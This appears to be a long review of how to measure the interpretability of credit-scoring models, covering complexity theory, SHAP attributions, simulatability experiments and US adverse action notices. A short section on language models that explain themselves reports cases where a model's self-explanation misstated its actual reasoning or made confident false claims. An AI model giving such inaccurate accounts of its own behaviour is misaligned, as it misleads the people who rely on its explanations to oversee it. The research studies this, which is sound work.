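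A tree has no such order, because a feature can matter on one branch and be irrelevant on another. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for ordinary decision trees. However, counting the combinations that lead to a "yes" is easy for a tree. A path that tests 3 of 24 features covers 2²¹ combinations, and the total is the sum over the paths that end in "yes". Counting is harder for a linear model, because it means finding how many sets of weights reach the cut-off, a version of the knapsack problem. Barceló and colleagues therefore find no clear order between the two families, since smallest sufficient reasons are easier to find for linear models and counting is easier for trees.

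Most questions are easier to answer for both families than for neural networks. The exception is counting, which falls in the same complexity class for linear models and networks. Even there, a fast method can approximate the count for any linear model, while under standard assumptions no fast method can do so for all networks. Barceló and colleagues also show that, with limits on the precision of the weights and a further standard assumption, finding the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6.

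The results support the common view that linear models and trees are easier to explain than neural networks. But they describe how the required computation grows for the hardest models in a family, so they are little help in comparing two particular models. With 24 yes-or-no features, a computer can try all 16.8 million inputs and answer every question for any of the three families. A one-unit network is trivial to analyse even though neural networks as a family are in a harder class.

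The ranking also assumes access to the model's description, so the lender could not use it to score the vendor's model through queries. Computing time is not the same as a reader's effort. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this and do not present their measure as the definitive notion of interpretability.

The order can change again if the question concerns the whole model instead of one applicant. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) proves that selecting features that suffice for every input is harder than selecting them for one input when the model is linear, but easier when it is a decision tree or neural network.

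### Additive models

Additive models sum one curve per feature, and many practitioners regard them as interpretable. In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) extend the analysis to three types, which use smooth piecewise polynomials, small neural networks or boosted trees for the curves. They find that the computation an explanation requires depends on both the kind of input and the kind of curve.

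If each feature has a short, fixed list of possible values, a program can find the smallest change and the smallest sufficient reason in polynomial time for all three types. It tries every value of each feature, finds the highest and lowest points of that feature's curve, and ranks the features by how far they can move the sum. If the features are continuous, this still works for smooth polynomials, because a formula gives the extremes. For curves made by neural networks or boosted trees, finding the extremes can be hard, and finding the smallest change becomes NP-complete.

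How much an additive structure helps depends on the question and the type of feature. When each feature takes values from a short list, additive versions of neural networks and tree ensembles are easier to explain than the ordinary versions for four of the questions that Bassan and colleagues study. When features are continuous, the only proven advantage is in finding the smallest sufficient reason. Interaction strength, the measure from Molnar and colleagues, is zero for every additive model, so it cannot reflect these differences.

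The choice of output also affects how hard SHAP values are to compute. For an additive model that returns a score, they take polynomial time if the curves are smooth or the features have short lists of values. If the model returns only a decision, computing them is #P-complete, because the output after the cut-off is no longer a sum of separate effects. A lender with an additive model should therefore compute SHAP values for the log-odds instead of the decision. Bassan and colleagues add that grouping continuous values into bins, which many additive models already do, can make a hard question easy.

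### What attributions leave open

Even exact SHAP values may not answer the question an applicant cares about. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) shows that, for moderately rich families of models, conclusions about a model's behaviour can be no better than random guessing if they rest on feature attributions that are complete and linear. Attributions are complete if they add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, such as the average output. They are linear if the attributions for a sum of models are the sums of the individual models' attributions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks, have both properties.

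Two models that use only the debt ratio show how this can happen. Suppose the five debt ratios in the table are equally common.

| Debt ratio | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk in model A | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Risk in model B | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

For an applicant with a debt ratio of 30 percent, both models return 0.30, which is 0.05 above the average. No other feature has any effect, so debt has a SHAP value of 0.05 in both. Paying off debt lowers the applicant's risk in model A and raises it in model B. Anyone who tries to infer the direction of this effect from the SHAP value must give the same answer for both models, and will be wrong about one of them.

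The theorem shows that a positive SHAP value does not by itself mean that reducing the feature would reduce the output. A value of zero does not mean that the model ignores the feature either, as the example of the applicant with an average debt ratio in the previous section showed. The theorem does not show that SHAP values are miscalculated, or that they mislead for every model.

The result also has exceptions. Neither model in the table is linear, but if the auditor knows that a model is linear, a positive SHAP value for an above-average debt ratio shows that the predicted risk rises with debt. Gradients also correctly describe the effect of very small changes, though they are useless for trees, whose output is flat between thresholds. The same SHAP value thus supports more conclusions about the lender's regression than about the vendor's trees. A metric that gives both explanations the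 same score because they have the same length and format would hide this difference.

Queries can answer questions that the attribution leaves open. If the lender resubmits the application with a debt ratio of 20 percent, model A returns 0.10 and model B returns 0.35. Bilodeau and colleagues find that, once the question is well defined, evaluating the model many times can work better than many complex attribution methods. The lender could therefore learn more by first writing down its applicants' questions than by computing another set of attributions.

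### What the auditor already knows

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines informativeness relative to the auditor's prior knowledge. The definition starts with all the models that the auditor considers possible, keeps those that give the observed prediction, and then uses the explanation to rule out every model for which it would be false. The explanation is informative if, for some random samples of new cases, the remaining models can produce fewer patterns of predictions than were possible before the explanation was applied.

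By this standard, SHAP values and anchors are uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, but they become informative if the auditor knows that the tree is shallow. The paper proves similar results for counterfactuals, which are changed inputs that would reverse the decision, and for gradients, which are informative only if there are limits on how steeply and unevenly the output can change. The negative results also hold for any finite number of explanations.

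An anchor that is right 99 percent of the time still allows any pattern of decisions for the next ten applicants, because a tree of unlimited size can place the 1 percent of exceptions exactly where those applicants fall. But requiring an explanation to rule out some pattern of decisions is a demanding standard. A risk manager who learns that the rule holds for 99 percent of applicants in a region has learned something useful, even if no particular decision is certain. The result is better read as a warning against firm conclusions about individual cases than as proof that anchors are worthless.

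Günther and colleagues suggest that explanations include information about the model's robustness or stability. For instance, the vendor could disclose a limit on how fast the predicted risk can change, without revealing the model's trees. Knowing the model family can save even more work. If the interface returns exact probabilities, an auditor who knows that a model is a logistic regression on 24 numeric features can recover every coefficient from 25 well-chosen queries.

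### Correlated features

The theorems above concern a single, fixed model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) consider retraining in *The Attribution Impossibility*. They give a short, computer-checked proof that, if features are strongly correlated and otherwise interchangeable, no ranking of features can match each trained model, stay the same after retraining, and rank every pair of features all at once. For example, training twice with different random seeds can produce one model that relies more on income and another that relies more on the debt ratio. A ranking that stays the same for both models must be wrong about one of them or call the two features tied.

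Averaging SHAP values over many trained models gives a stable result, but interchangeable features come out tied. Caraker and colleagues recommend using at least 25 models. The lender can average over retrained versions of its own regression, but it cannot retrain the vendor's trees. The theorem does not rule out ranking the features of the vendor's one deployed model, although the ranking may change with the next update.

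The size of the effect depends on the model family. Under simplifying assumptions about how boosting chooses its splits, if two features have correlation ρ, the one that a boosted model happens to use first gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times as much importance as the other. At a correlation of 0.8, that is 2.8 times as much. Lasso, a penalised regression, gives all the importance to one of the two, while a large random forest divides it almost equally. On the same data, a score that rewards concentrated importance would rank Lasso above boosted trees, and boosted trees above a random forest, because of how each family handles correlated features.

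## Experiments on predicting a model from its explanations

The theorems show what a reader could conclude from an explanation. To find out what people actually conclude, researchers show them explanations and ask them to predict the model's outputs for new or altered inputs. The score measures how well people can do this, which is called simulatability.

The test needs only an explanation and the model's answers to the test inputs, so it works without access to parameters. It accepts explanations of any form, so it can score 24 coefficients, a tree diagram and four written reasons in the same unit. A table of 10,000 numbers would score badly because hardly anyone could use it. Complexity scores computed from predictions might approximate the effort of using an explanation, but a test with readers measures it directly.

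### Scoring the predictions

The test inputs must differ from the explained ones. A reader who has just read "refused because of high debt" can say that the model refused that applicant without understanding the model.

*Explainable predictive process monitoring* distinguishes two tasks. In forward simulation, readers predict the output for a given input. In counterfactual simulation, they say which changes to the input would produce a different output. Language model researchers use a similar name, counterfactual simulatability, for predicting the output on an altered input, which is closer to forward simulation.

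Some models are easy to guess without any explanation. Suppose the vendor's trees approve 90 of 100 test applications, while the lender's regression approves 60. A reader who always answers "approve" is right 90 percent of the time for the trees and 60 percent for the regression. The researcher therefore needs a baseline, which is the accuracy of readers who see the same cases without an explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

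Normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A score of 1 means that the explanation made every prediction correct, 0 means that it made no difference, and a negative score means that it misled readers. In the example, the ranking depends on whether the score uses the baseline:

| | Vendor's trees | Lender's regression |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without explanation | 90% | 60% |
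| Correct with explanation | 93% | 84% |
| Gain | 3 points | 24 points |
| Normalised gain | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Both rankings are useful. A risk manager who only wants to anticipate decisions will do better with the trees, but readers learned more from the regression's explanation. The normalised score becomes unstable when the baseline is high. If readers get 98 of 100 cases right without an explanation, one more correct answer raises the score from 0 to 0.5.

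*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) gives an earlier definition, which lets readers decline to predict when an explanation doesn't tell them enough. It scores generality (how far an explanation applies to new inputs) and precision (how often readers' inferences match the model's outputs). Mayne and colleagues point out that the definition has no baseline, because it doesn't measure readers' accuracy without the explanation.

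### The same regression with and without its coefficients

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, kept the model's predictions constant and changed only what participants saw. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear regression. The model used either two features (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight, and participants saw either its coefficients or only its inputs and outputs.

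The first experiment had 1,250 participants, with about 250 in each of these four groups and a fifth group that had no model. Those with a model first practised on ten apartments, for which they saw its prediction and the actual price. They then guessed what it would predict for 12 new ones. The simulation error is the absolute difference between the model's prediction m and the participant's guess u:

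Simulation error = |m − u|

On the ten new apartments with ordinary layouts, the two-feature and eight-feature models gave the same rounded predictions. For these apartments, participants who saw two coefficients had the lowest error, as the researchers had predicted. Those who saw all eight had the highest error, even compared with the groups that saw no coefficients. The researchers noticed this second result only after the experiment, but it appeared again in a repeat with 750 new participants and lower apartment prices.

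Unlike a score computed from queries alone, simulation error can distinguish a regression with visible coefficients from the same regression with hidden ones, because the readers received different explanations. It also shows that publishing a model's parameters can make its predictions harder to anticipate. Readers had all the information they needed on the screen to reproduce the eight-feature predictions, so the obstacle was probably the mental arithmetic. The lender's regression has 24 terms, three times as many.

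Better simulation did not lead to better decisions. Participants who saw the two coefficients followed the model no more closely than those with the hidden eight-feature model, although most would have done better by accepting the model's predictions. Seeing the coefficients also made people worse at correcting a serious mistake. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, and people who could see the coefficients stayed closer to that price. In a later experiment, a note pointing out the unusual layout almost removed the difference, which suggests that the coefficients had distracted people from the layout.

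Decisions also depend on what people hear about a model's accuracy. In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (Chae, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 179 people were asked to accept or reject loan applications with a model's help. Some were told that the model was 96 percent accurate, and others 63 percent. Both the stated accuracy and the style of explanation had significant effects. An experiment that compares decisions made with two models therefore needs to control what participants believe about each model's accuracy, or it may measure their confidence in the models instead of their understanding.

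### Ratings and tests after a refused loan

John-Mathews (2021), in *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, compared what people thought they understood with what they could answer. He asked 400 French adults to imagine that a bank's algorithm, which used six facts about each applicant, had refused them a loan of €1,500 over 26 months.

One group of 100 got no explanation. Another saw a logistic regression as a table of points, in which the applicant scored 201 and needed more than 210 to get the loan. The other two groups got explanations of a small neural network that also refused the loan. One saw SHAP values as red and green bars, and the other read two counterfactuals, such as "less than 12 months" for the duration of the loan. The two models predicted about equally well.

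Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7 and then answered two test questions on each of three topics. The table gives the average rating and the average number of correct answers out of two.

| Measure | No explanation | Points table | SHAP bars | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating: I understand the algorithm | 4.06 | 4.90 | 4.45 | 3.98 |
| Test: which facts helped or hurt | 1.06 | 1.36 | 1.52 | 1.16 |
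| Rating: I could change my request to get the loan | 3.97 | 4.84 | 4.46 | 4.86 |
| Test: how to change the request | 0.49 | 1.36 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| Rating: I could predict other cases | 3.93 | 5.02 | 4.31 | 4.36 |
| Test: effect of other changes | 0.78 | 1.22 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

The SHAP group felt significantly more able to change the outcome than the group without an explanation, but did hardly any better on the test. The counterfactual group felt more able to predict other cases, but did worse than people who had read no explanation. If the lender asked refused applicants only how well they understood, it would miss both problems.

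John-Mathews concludes that black-box explanations can get ratings similar to a transparent model's but leave people with a weaker understanding. The results in the table only partly support this. The points table got higher ratings than the SHAP bars on all three topics, but the SHAP group did best at saying which facts had helped or hurt. Applying the normalised gain to the test scores gives the SHAP bars 0.49, 0.04 and 0.02 on the three topics, and the points table 0.32, 0.58 and 0.36.

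The questions suit some formats better than others. A red or green bar shows whether a fact hurt or helped. In the points table every fact adds points, so a reader has to notice that the applicant's instalment rate added 36 when another rate would have added 39. Unlike the bars, the table also lists the points for values the applicant doesn't have, such as life insurance instead of a car. The tests therefore partly measure which facts each format contains. This is fair, since applicants do ask about other values, but which format scores best depends on the mix of questions.

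The study is also limited because all participants saw the same applicant. Its significance tests compare each explanation with no explanation, not with the other explanations, so the 0.16 lead of the SHAP bars over the points table could be due to chance.

### Two public policy tasks

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, concluded instead that black boxes may be as explainable to users as interpretable models. They recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 in real estate. The education models predicted whether a student would fail, and the housing models predicted whether a house would sell for at least $645,000.

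Each participant saw one interpretable model and one black box. The interpretable model was either a decision tree with its diagram or a linear regression with its formula, and the black box was a random forest with or without SHAP values. For each model, participants predicted the output for one student or house and named the feature that most influenced the model's predictions overall.

On the prediction task, the difference between interpretable and black-box models was not significant in either field (p = 0.296 in both). However, the experiment was too small to show that the two kinds are equally easy to predict. The published statistics imply that 13 participants predicted only one kind of model correctly and 20 predicted only the other correctly. Among 160 people, this is a gap of about 4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7 points.

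Grouping the models also hid differences between them. In housing, participants predicted the tree significantly better than either the linear regression or the forest without SHAP values. They predicted the forest with SHAP values about as well as the tree. Each group contained one presentation that worked well and one that worked badly, so the averages were close.

The prediction task had no baseline in which people guessed without any information, and it used only four students and four houses. About three quarters of the real cases in each field belong to one class. If the forest happened to predict the common class for more of the four cases, people could guess its predictions more easily without understanding it any better.

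The next table shows how many people in the second task named the first-year grade for the education models and the house grade for the housing models. These appear to be the correct answers.

| Model and presentation | Education | Housing |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree with diagram | 65 of 83 (78%) | 20 of 76 (26%) |
| Linear regression with formula | 72 of 77 (94%) | 71 of 84 (85%) |
| Random forest alone | 60 of 69 (87%) | 45 of 72 (63%) |
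| Random forest with SHAP | 87 of 91 (96%) | 75 of 88 (85%) |

Bell and colleagues report no significant difference here either, but the housing counts don't fit that result. If house grade was the correct answer for every model, people gave 120 correct answers out of 160 for the black boxes and 91 out of 160 for the interpretable models. A gap that large would be significant however the answers pair up within participants. Nearly all of the gap comes from the decision tree.

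The tree's low score is weak evidence of how well people can follow a tree. All participants had already seen the importance of each feature in an overview. Bell and colleagues think that many then looked at the diagram and picked the feature at the top or at one of the ends. The forest without SHAP values had no diagram to distract participants from the overview, so it was a black box with an explanation that happened to answer the question.

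According to the paper's discussion, the two kinds of model did not differ on any of the four measures, including ratings of understanding and confusion. But its statistics show that participants found the interpretable models more confusing in both fields and felt they understood them less in housing.

The paper also suggests that black boxes may be both the most accurate and the most explainable. In housing, the best black box, XGBoost, beat the best interpretable model by 7 points on precision among the top quarter of predictions, but no participant saw XGBoost. The random forest used in the experiment had the same precision as the decision tree, 0.78.

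### Ratings by medical students

In *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!*, Herm, Heinrich and colleagues (2022) asked medical students to rate explanations from five kinds of model from 1 to 7. One hundred students rated models that predict heart disease from a table of patient data, and 101 rated models that detect tumours in brain scans.

On the heart data, the median rating was 6 for the decision tree, 5 for the random forest, 4 for linear regression, 3.5 for a support vector machine and 2 for a neural network. On the brain scans, the tree and the forest both got 4. An earlier study by Wanner, Herm and colleagues (2021), which used four datasets, also found that perceived explainability doesn't fall steadily as performance rises.

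The forest's good ratings probably reflect what Herm and colleagues showed the students, which did not include all 100 trees. The students saw no explanation for the neural network, so its rating of 2 reflects the absence of one.

A second experiment with 98 students shows the influence of format more clearly, because it used one neural network for brain scans and changed only the explanation. The median rating was 2 with no explanation, 3 with a picture of the areas the network generally relies on, and 6 with a highlight of the area that mattered in that particular scan. With the highlight, the network was rated higher than the decision tree, which the earlier group had given a 4.

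Herm and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the students understood any of the models. Their results show which explanations students like at first sight, which may affect whether doctors use a system. But the results can't be used to rank model families by how well people can predict them.

### Why the experiments disagree

Differences in format, question and measure could produce most of the disagreement, even if model families did not differ. Linear models are the clearest example. Readers did poorly in Bell and colleagues' housing task, where they had to put a house's values into a formula and compare the result with a cut-off. John-Mathews presented a logistic regression as whole-number points for six facts, and his readers did better with it than with either black-box explanation on two of three tests. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that a linear model was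 the easiest presentation to predict when two coefficients were visible and the hardest when eight were.

Format also matters among other transparent models. *Explainable predictive process monitoring* describes a 2011 experiment by Huysmans and colleagues in which 51 non-experts used decision tables, decision trees and rules to work out a model's classifications. Participants did significantly better with the tables than with the trees or rules.

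Readers' own knowledge can also affect how they predict a model. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023) tested LIME and SHAP explanations of a neural network that sorted Boston housing into three price classes. In a trial run, participants relied on what they already believed about features such as the crime rate, so the researchers renamed the features F1 to F5. In the main study, 46 people at first predicted the model equally well with LIME and SHAP. Adding explanations of misclassified and counterfactual cases improved their predictions, which were then better with LIME than with SHAP.

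Hiding the column names makes the test cleaner but less realistic, because a risk manager always knows that a column contains debt. A good alternative is a baseline group that sees the real names but no explanation. Its accuracy includes what people can guess from common sense, so any gain above it comes from the explanation.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of model family. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used only linear models, and Bell and colleagues changed the model family and the explanation format together. John-Mathews came closest by choosing an applicant for whom both models produced the same post-hoc explanation, but he too used a different format for each model. He could have separated the two effects by also showing SHAP bars for the logistic regression.

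### Language models as readers

Experiments with people are small. Bell and colleagues collected one prediction per person per model. A language model can read an explanation and make thousands of predictions, and researchers score it in the same way. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the reader predicts the answer to an altered question twice:

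Without explanation: ŷ₁ = P(x, y, x′)

With explanation: ŷ₂ = P(x, y, e, x′)

P is the reader, x the original input, y the model's answer to it, e the explanation and x′ the altered input. The explanation is useful if ŷ₂ matches the model's real answer to x′ more often than ŷ₁ does. The paper uses this procedure to compare feature attributions put into words with reasons that a model writes itself, so the procedure can compare explanations that start in different formats.

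Unlike the ratings that a language model gives in XAI-Arena, each of these predictions is either right or wrong.

### Language models that explain themselves

Most recent work applies the test to language models that write their own explanations. The test requires only query access, since an auditor can ask for an answer and an explanation, then change the question and ask again.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on pairs of yes-or-no questions made from seven datasets. For example, one question describes a patient and asks whether they have heart disease, and the paired question describes another patient from the same dataset who differs in at most two features. Using real records avoids impossible patients. Five other language models predicted the tested model's answers with and without its explanations, for 7,000 pairs of questions.

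Explanations raised readers' accuracy for all 18 models, by 4 to 11 percentage points. The normalised gain ranged from 0.11 to 0.37, so for the best models explanations corrected about a third of the readers' mistakes. Explanations written by a different model that had given the same answer helped less, even when that model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.

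Some explanations led all five readers to predict the wrong answer, in about 6 to 9 percent of cases for the larger models and up to 15 percent for the smallest. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between a car continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to continue and explained that it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The first answer and its explanation looked consistent, so the problem was visible only after the question was changed.

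*Would this change your answer?* (August 2026) reports less encouraging results. It asked two Qwen models to explain unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts. Their ordinary explanations did not help any of five readers, which ranged from the small Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. After further training, the explanations helped the weak readers but hurt the strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

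The type of task may account for much of the difference. A row of patient data has a few named features, and an explanation can identify which of them mattered, but an odd response to an open-ended prompt could have many causes. The results for the trained models also show that the same explanations can score positive or negative depending on the reader, so a simulatability score means little unless the researcher says who or what the reader was.

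Open-ended answers also need a different scoring rule, because no reader can predict a whole summary word for word. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) instead tests whether the explanation narrows down the possible answers, for example to summaries that mention an opening ceremony.

### What automated readers can replace

Language models are good at testing whether an explanation contains information that helps predict the model it explains. They can cover many more cases than people can, which makes small differences measurable. The lender could have several language models predict the trees' outputs for altered applications, with and without the vendor's stated reasons for 1,000 decisions. If the reasons don't improve any language model's predictions, they probably won't help applicants much either.

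Automated readers are much less suitable for measuring human effort. A capable language model can add up 24 terms or follow a long list of rules, so it could predict the lender's regression almost perfectly from its coefficients, whereas the people in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiment struggled with eight terms. If the lender used only automated readers, it might conclude that a table of 24 coefficients is an ideal explanation for a refused applicant.

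Automated readers also can't show whether people are overconfident, as John-Mathews' participants were, whether a diagram distracts them from the right answer, or whether a loan officer will notice a model's mistake. These outcomes depend on human attention and prior beliefs, so the lender would have to test them with its own staff and applicants.

Only a test can show whether automated readers at least rank explanations in the same order as people do, and the result may differ between formats. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests both human users and language models as readers, with and without explanations. The lender could run a small version of this test by giving 50 altered applications to both kinds of reader before relying on the automated ones for the rest.

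## Explaining credit denials: a case from practice

A US lender that refuses a consumer's application must give the applicant an explanation, called an adverse action notice. This duty applies whether the lender uses a points-based scorecard or boosted trees, so it would have to give reasons in the same kind of notice for decisions made with its own regression or the vendor's model. The law sets the notice's purpose and some of its content, so this case shows how far a concrete setting can guide the choice of a metric.

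### The duty to give reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires creditors to give applicants the principal reasons for a refusal, or to tell them that they may ask for those reasons. Regulation B sets out the details, and the CFPB, the federal regulator for consumer finance, publishes the official interpretation. The reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Creditors do not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The CFPB considers more than four reasons unlikely to help the applicant.

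Creditors may choose their own method of selecting the reasons for a denial. The official interpretation describes two. In both, the creditor compares the applicant's score on each factor with an average and names the factors with the largest shortfalls. One method uses the average among applicants at or slightly above the passing score, and the other uses the average among all applicants. This is easy with a scorecard, which awards points for each factor. Boosted trees have no such points, so the creditor first needs an explainer.

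Shanklin, Němeček and Biega describe two purposes of credit denial notices in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. Creditors who must state their reasons are less likely to discriminate, and applicants can see where they fell short or spot errors in their records.

In 2022 the CFPB stated that the notice duty applies in full to decisions by complex algorithms, but it withdrew that guidance in 2025. It then amended Regulation B, effective July 21, 2026. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, reports that the amendment removed the "effects test" for policies with a disparate impact, narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants, and added conditions for special-purpose credit programmes. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* quotes a former CFPB official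 who thinks that courts may reject the rule. That dispute does not concern the notices, and the interpretation on the CFPB's website in August 2026 still contained the accuracy requirement.

### Three choices in every faithfulness score

Reasons that must accurately describe what the model scored must be faithful, but this requirement does not define how to measure faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues divide a faithfulness criterion into three choices: which inputs to compare, which model response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. The simplest form of comprehensiveness compares the model's score before and after all the named features are removed, while AOPC averages the fall in score over several comparisons.

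They rewrite eight published criteria in this form and sort them into three groups.

| Group | What the explanation is taken to claim | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Its numbers match or track changes in the score | Explanation infidelity, faithfulness correlation |
| Dependence | Disturbing the named features moves the score | Comprehensiveness, AOPC, prediction gap on important features |
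| Retained support and invariance | The named features keep the score high, or the others hardly matter | Sufficiency, insertion AUC, prediction gap on unimportant features |

Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change in the score that the attributions predict and the change that occurs. Faithfulness correlation replaces random sets of features and correlates each set's total attribution with the resulting fall in the score. Insertion AUC starts from an uninformative input, restores the top-ranked features first, and measures how quickly the score recovers. The two prediction gaps add random noise to features and record the size of the change, whether up or down. A feature that lowered the applicant's risk can therefore score well on the first prediction gap, even though it makes no sense as a reason for refusing credit.

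All eight criteria use the model only through its outputs, so the lender could compute them for the vendor's trees. But the criteria can still rank explanations differently. Shanklin and colleagues call two criteria rank-non-equivalent if, for some model and input, they rank two explanations of the same output in opposite orders.

In one of their examples, an applicant has a past delinquency, which adds 3 to the log-odds of default, and several recent credit inquiries, which add 2.5. A short credit history and high utilisation (use of most of the available credit) add another 4, but only when they occur together. If an approved reference profile without these problems has log-odds of −4, the applicant's log-odds are 5.5, a default risk of almost 1. The table compares two possible notices.

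| Factors named in the notice | Risk after replacing them with the reference values | Risk if only they keep the applicant's values |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency and inquiries | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Delinquency and utilisation | 0.18 | 0.27 |

The second notice scores better on comprehensiveness because replacing its factors lowers the risk further, but the first scores better on sufficiency because its factors alone preserve more of the risk. In a separate example with four features and three explanations, Shanklin and colleagues show that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each rank a different explanation first.

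Shanklin and colleagues argue that neither criterion has to be wrong. A list of two factors could mean that the refusal depended on them or that they were enough to cause it, and one of these can be true when the other is false. This argument is persuasive for comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which define different quantities. It is less clear for choices such as the replacement value, where they accept that the issue may sometimes be measurement error.

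The disagreement in the table comes entirely from the interaction between credit history and utilisation. In a regression without interactions, replacing a set of factors lowers the log-odds by the sum of their contributions, and keeping only that set preserves the same sum. With one reference profile and a fixed number of reasons, the same notice must therefore score best on both criteria. This disagreement cannot arise with the lender's regression, but it may with the vendor's trees.

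### A procedure from Wells Fargo

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, proposed a way to select reasons for any model. They worked at the bank Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for it. With correlated features grouped, the procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
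2. Group closely related features, such as several measures of late payment, into one factor.
3. Switch the factors from the reference values to the applicant's in every possible order, and average the change in log-odds that each factor causes.
4. Name the factors with the largest averages.

The calculation is a form of the Shapley value called Baseline Shapley, and it needs only queries to the model. With the inputs grouped into five factors, it takes 32 queries per applicant. For a regression without interactions, a factor's contribution is its coefficient times the applicant's difference from the reference. The lender could therefore get contributions for both models in the same unit and from the same starting point.

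Nair and colleagues tried the procedure on a neural network trained on simulated data for 50,000 credit card customers, with a cut-off of 0.25. One refused applicant had a predicted risk of 0.86. Without grouping, three of the four largest contributions were measures of late payment, so a notice with four reasons would have listed much the same problem three times. With grouping, late payments accounted for 76 percent of the difference from the reference and the age of the applicant's credit for 30 percent, while other factors made small negative contributions.

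Shanklin and colleagues show that choosing the largest Baseline Shapley contributions is equivalent to maximising a variant of faithfulness correlation. A notice scores higher when replacing more of its factors tends to coincide with larger falls in the log-odds. They then ask which parts of this criterion the legal setting supports, focusing on the inputs that the criterion compares.

The setting fairly clearly supports a reference close to the standard for approval. The notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, one of the official examples uses applicants near the passing score, and applicants need to know where they fell short of that standard. The procedure allows such a reference, but Nair and colleagues used the 75th percentile of each feature in their illustration, a profile with a risk of only 0.016. Another of their applicants had a risk of 0.294,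 just over the cut-off. About 93 percent of the difference in log-odds between that applicant and the reference lies below the cut-off, so the explanation mostly concerns differences among applicants the model would approve.

Even for a transparent model, more than one reference profile can lie close to the cut-off. In the toy regression from the first section, the refused applicant had a debt ratio of 30 percent and two late payments. Suppose the cut-off is 0.20. A profile with a debt ratio of 20 percent and no late payments just passes, and so does one with 13 percent and one late payment. Compared with the first profile, debt contributes 0.8 and late payments 1.0. Compared with the second, debt contributes 1.36 and late payments 0.5. The leading reason changes from late payments to debt, although the model and the applicant are the same. Averaging over people who barely passed, as in the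 official example, would at least settle the choice of reference by a rule.

It remains an open question how to treat interactions. In the example with four problems, Baseline Shapley splits the joint effect of 4 equally between credit history and utilisation, giving each 2. The notice therefore names delinquency and inquiries, the pair that scored better on sufficiency. But correcting utilisation alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either named factor. If the utilisation figure were a mistake in the credit record, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. With a cut-off of 0.25, the applicant would still be refused after correcting both named problems, but would be approved after correcting delinquency and utilisation.

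Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone does not always work. When two problems are each enough to trigger the same penalty, correcting only one changes nothing, so the ranking assigns no effect to either. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the law requires principal reasons but has no rule for dividing a joint effect. They also leave the other two choices, the favourable response and the way of combining results, for future work.

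Nair and colleagues would restrict the models as well as the explanations. They want predicted risk to change continuously, and object that a decision tree can assign very different risks to two nearly identical applicants on either side of a split. This is a fair concern about scores, but any cut-off also separates nearly identical applicants, even when the scores come from a regression.

*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) extends the approach by averaging over several passing applicants instead of using one reference. According to the paper, contributions can add up exactly even if the references were inappropriate. A large contribution from a group also does not determine which field to name, since a revolving credit group might reflect high utilisation, a high balance or a low limit.

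The paper also notes that adding up SHAP values within a group does not generally give the group's own Shapley value. Suppose three features raise the log-odds by 3 only when all are present. If the lender treats them as separate factors, each gets 1, so two of them add up to 2. If the lender treats those two as one factor, that factor gets 1.5. The lender therefore needs to group the features the same way for both models before calculating the values, rather than only putting the results under the same headings afterwards.

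### Tests of explanation tools on credit models

The most detailed public test of such tools predates these analyses. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner and Spiess (2023) worked with FinRegLab, a US nonprofit research organisation, using a national credit bureau's data on about 650,000 credit card applicants. They built a logistic regression and a small neural network with 44 features, and an XGBoost model and a larger neural network with 652. The AUC was 0.82 for the regression and 0.87 for XGBoost. Seven companies took part in the wider study, and the researchers added open-source versions of SHAP and LIME.

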